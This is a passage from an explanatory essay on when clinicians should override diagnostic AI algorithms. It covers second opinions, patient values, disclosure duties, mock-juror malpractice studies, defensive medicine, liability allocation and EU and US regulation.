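Many guidelines require that clinicians be able to overrule an algorithm, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that few specify when they should. A doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could then reject a reliable one. Pozzi and colleagues have no documented medical example of this harm, so they cite a roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, that seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. The ear and endoscopy studies, in which only a quarter to a third of overrides were right, are more relevant evidence.

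Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor gives an opinion whenever an algorithm contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision, which a doctor and an algorithm cannot do.

A second opinion can help even if nobody discusses their reasons. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 women at a screening service have cancer. A radiologist and an algorithm each detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 187 women. If a second radiologist, equally accurate and also independent, decides those cases, the service will miss about 5 cancers instead of the first radiologist's 10, and recall about 27 healthy women instead of 95. But if the second radiologist always made the same mistakes as the first, the service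 would still miss 10 cancers and recall 95 healthy women.

Real radiologists are somewhere in between. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three algorithms checked 3,902 scans for bleeding in the brain. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these. If her opinion had settled each disagreement, the two radiologists would have outvoted a correct algorithm in the other eight cases.

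Pozzi and colleagues point out that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment. The delay matters much less in breast screening, where consensus meetings are already routine. In any setting, the rule does nothing when the doctor and the algorithm agree on the wrong answer.

Pozzi and colleagues want doctors to ask what kind of disagreement they face and what role the algorithm has in the decision, rather than follow a general rule. They think a disagreement can be useful because it makes the doctor reconsider. For example, Dr Parker might decide on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the algorithm had first proposed.

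This is sensible advice, but it offers little help to a doctor who has reconsidered and still disagrees. A compromise can also be worse than either plan if, for example, a short course exposes the patient to bleeding without giving enough protection against clots. The proposal's most useful part is the question about kinds of disagreement. If Dr Parker thinks the algorithm's estimate of the patient's risks is wrong, she needs evidence about those risks. If she accepts the estimate but thinks the patient would weigh the risks differently, she needs to ask the patient.

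### What only the patient can decide

In the imaginary case, the patient is worried about bleeding because of bad experiences with blood thinners. The earlier bleed raises the risk of another, but it is in the medical history, and the algorithm was built to adjust its advice for patients who bleed easily. If Dr Parker counts the bleed again, she commits correlation neglect. But the patient's dread of another bleed is new information, and it affects how much a bleed would harm them.

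Suppose a full dose would prevent three dangerous clots and cause four major bleeds in every 100 such patients. Treatment is worthwhile only if a clot is more than 4/3 times as bad as a bleed. An algorithm whose developers treated a clot as twice as bad will recommend the drug. A patient who considers the two equally bad should refuse it, even if all of the algorithm's predictions are correct. Dr Parker would be right to override the recommendation, but this would not show that she is better than the algorithm at predicting clots or bleeds.

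But she has to ask the patient, or she may mistake her own caution for the patient's. A hospital could help by having the algorithm display the risks of clots and bleeds separately. If it shows only a recommendation, the developers have already chosen how to weigh the two risks, and the doctor and patient may not realise this.

Patients also have a claim to be given reasons. Pozzi and colleagues argue that a doctor must be able to explain to a patient why she chose a treatment, and that this is difficult if she has simply deferred to an algorithm. But she can explain her choice without describing a neural network, by telling the patient how reliable the algorithm has been for similar people, what the alternatives are and what each might lead to. Giving reasons can also expose a mistake. If a doctor tells a man that she suspects heart failure because he stopped taking his water tablets, he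 can correct her if he never stopped.

Under American law, doctors must tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know before agreeing to care. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that this duty should include telling patients when AI played a meaningful part in a diagnosis. Courts already treat a trainee's participation or a change of surgeon as relevant. The proposed rule would not require doctors to explain the technology, and it would not give patients a veto over its use.

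The proposal depends on deciding when AI is a "meaningful participant", which is hard to judge if a radiologist barely glanced at its output. It could also add another form that patients sign without reading. It would be most useful when doctor and algorithm disagree, because a patient who knows that an algorithm flagged a clot and that the radiologist dismissed it can ask why or request a second opinion.

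### What mock jurors think

A doctor who overrides an algorithm may also have to justify that decision to a jury. In June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 ordinary people judged hypothetical malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed signs of lung cancer, and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

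The researchers randomly varied what people learned about AI. Some heard nothing about it, while others learned that an algorithm had flagged the abnormality or had missed it too. Some also learned the algorithm's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

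| What jurors heard about the algorithm | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the algorithm had flagged the cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of each case, so the algorithm's answer changed how people judged the mistake. The smaller gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

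Jurors may have had a good reason to be harsher when the algorithm had flagged the bleed. The flag suggests that the bleed was detectable, and it warned the radiologist to look again. But how much a warning should count depends on how often such warnings are false, which most people probably don't know. Bernstein told Brown University that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Jurors were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the algorithm when the researchers told them its error rate.

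In a follow-up experiment, Bernstein's team tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient whose brain bleed an algorithm had correctly flagged. The radiologist rejected the flag, and the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the algorithm's answer already visible, 74.7% of people sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without the algorithm and then again with it.

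The second radiologist had made the same mistake and harmed the patient just as badly, so people were judging the care taken and not the result, which is roughly what the law requires of them. Reading the scan first without the algorithm also has medical advantages, because the algorithm's answer cannot then anchor the radiologist's first impression. If she records that first reading, the hospital can use it to measure her accuracy and decide which cases to leave to her. But the extra reading takes time, which would offset some of what a hospital hoped to save with the algorithm. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the algorithm has also missed the abnormality.

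Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment in which researchers from Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. In some versions, the AI advised departing from standard care. The researchers concluded that doctors who followed such advice were probably safer from lawsuits than many people assumed.

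Real trials include expert witnesses and jury deliberation, so these percentages may not match real verdicts. Bettelheim also reports that there are few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology. Still, doctors may react to what they expect a jury to do, even if that expectation is wrong.

### How blame can discourage good overrides

A jury hears about an override only after it has gone badly. In the study of 3,902 brain scans, at least one radiologist or algorithm did not call the scan clear in 385 cases, and further review found no bleeding in 209 of those. Many of the algorithms' false alarms were easy to dismiss. A radiologist who dismisses one spares the patient further tests and perhaps the wrong treatment, but nobody sues her for it, so she gets no credit for it in court.

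Hindsight makes a radiologist's mistakes look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. An algorithm's coloured mark could have the same effect, especially if it stays in the records. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images.

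We can estimate the effect on a doctor's decisions by adding her own legal risk to the earlier threshold. Let *M* again be the harm of a missed disease and *F* the harm of a false alarm, and let *L* be the harm that she expects to suffer herself if she wrongly rejects a flag. If she gives her own harm the same weight as the patient's, she will follow up a flag whenever the probability of disease is above:

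*F* / (*F* + *M* + *L*)

If *M* is nine times *F* and she ignores *L*, her threshold is 10%. If she takes *L* into account and it is as large as *M*, her threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%. She will then follow up patients with a 7% risk, although this does them more harm than good on average. Of 1,000 such patients, 70 have the disease and 930 do not. Following up all of them prevents 70 misses but causes 930 false alarms, and 70 misses are only as harmful as 630 false alarms.

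Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. Accepting a false flag can do more harm than an unnecessary scan. The drug in the follow-up experiment was t-PA, which dissolves the clots that cause most strokes. If a radiologist wrongly reports a bleed because she fears a lawsuit, a patient who needs t-PA may not get it.

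Fear of lawsuits can also prevent bad overrides, but it will probably discourage correct ones too, because it does not help doctors tell a true flag from a false one.

### Who should pay for the harm

Clinicians have traditionally been legally responsible for diagnoses, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* observes, and opaque algorithms make it harder to prove what caused an error. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

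A doctor's freedom to override an algorithm can protect the company that sold it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are nevertheless holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

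The American Medical Association (AMA) wants new laws to move more of the responsibility to companies. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, it adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 calling for laws that protect doctors from liability for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. The AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable if a defective product harms a patient, and it wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for the harmful errors that result. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data.

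Publishing performance data is the easiest part to support. Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the algorithm's error rate, and clinicians need the same figures to decide when to override it. The protection for doctors who reject an algorithm's advice is harder to assess, because it would remove the penalty that discourages correct overrides but could also protect a doctor who ignored a good algorithm without looking at the scan. A patient harmed that way might have nobody to sue, since the doctor would be protected and the algorithm was not defective. Lawmakers could limit the protection to doctors who examined the case themselves and recorded why they disagreed.

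In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) points out that doctors risk liability both for following bad AI advice and for failing to use a good AI tool. He proposes treating the doctor and AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. However, a patient cannot sue such a unit, so a court would still have to divide the damages among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. He also wants hospitals to protect clinicians who override flawed advice. Clinicians often cannot know at the time whether the advice is flawed, so to be useful, the protection would have to cover reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

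An earlier AMA framework, from October 2026, offers a better basis for dividing responsibility. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. A developer who knows that a classifier relies on the letters in the corner of an X-ray should be responsible for the resulting errors, because a radiologist cannot see what the classifier relies on. A hospital should be responsible for a threshold it chose and did not check. A radiologist should be responsible for dismissing a clear warning without opening the scan.

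### What the rules expect of clinicians

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able "to disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to decide not to use the system. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, and those products should include most diagnostic software.

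Article 14 gives clinicians the power to override, but this protects patients only if clinicians can recognise when to use it. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists rejected the algorithm's answer almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. They had the power that Article 14 requires, but the patients in those videos would have been better off if the endoscopists had used it less. A hospital could comply with Article 14 and still need to measure whether its clinicians' overrides help.

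American law puts more emphasis on whether clinicians can check the reasons for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from this category, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. The FDA applies this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a classifier like CheXpert remains a device however well its outputs are explained.

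This condition makes sense for a points score such as Alvarado's, which a surgeon can check item by item. It is less convincing for a language model, which can write plausible reasons for almost any diagnosis. Clinicians may also fail to use the reasons they are given. Radiologists agreed with GPT-4's correct diagnoses just as often when the explanation was faulty. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but the FDA does not oversee much of the AI in health care because it is not a medical device.
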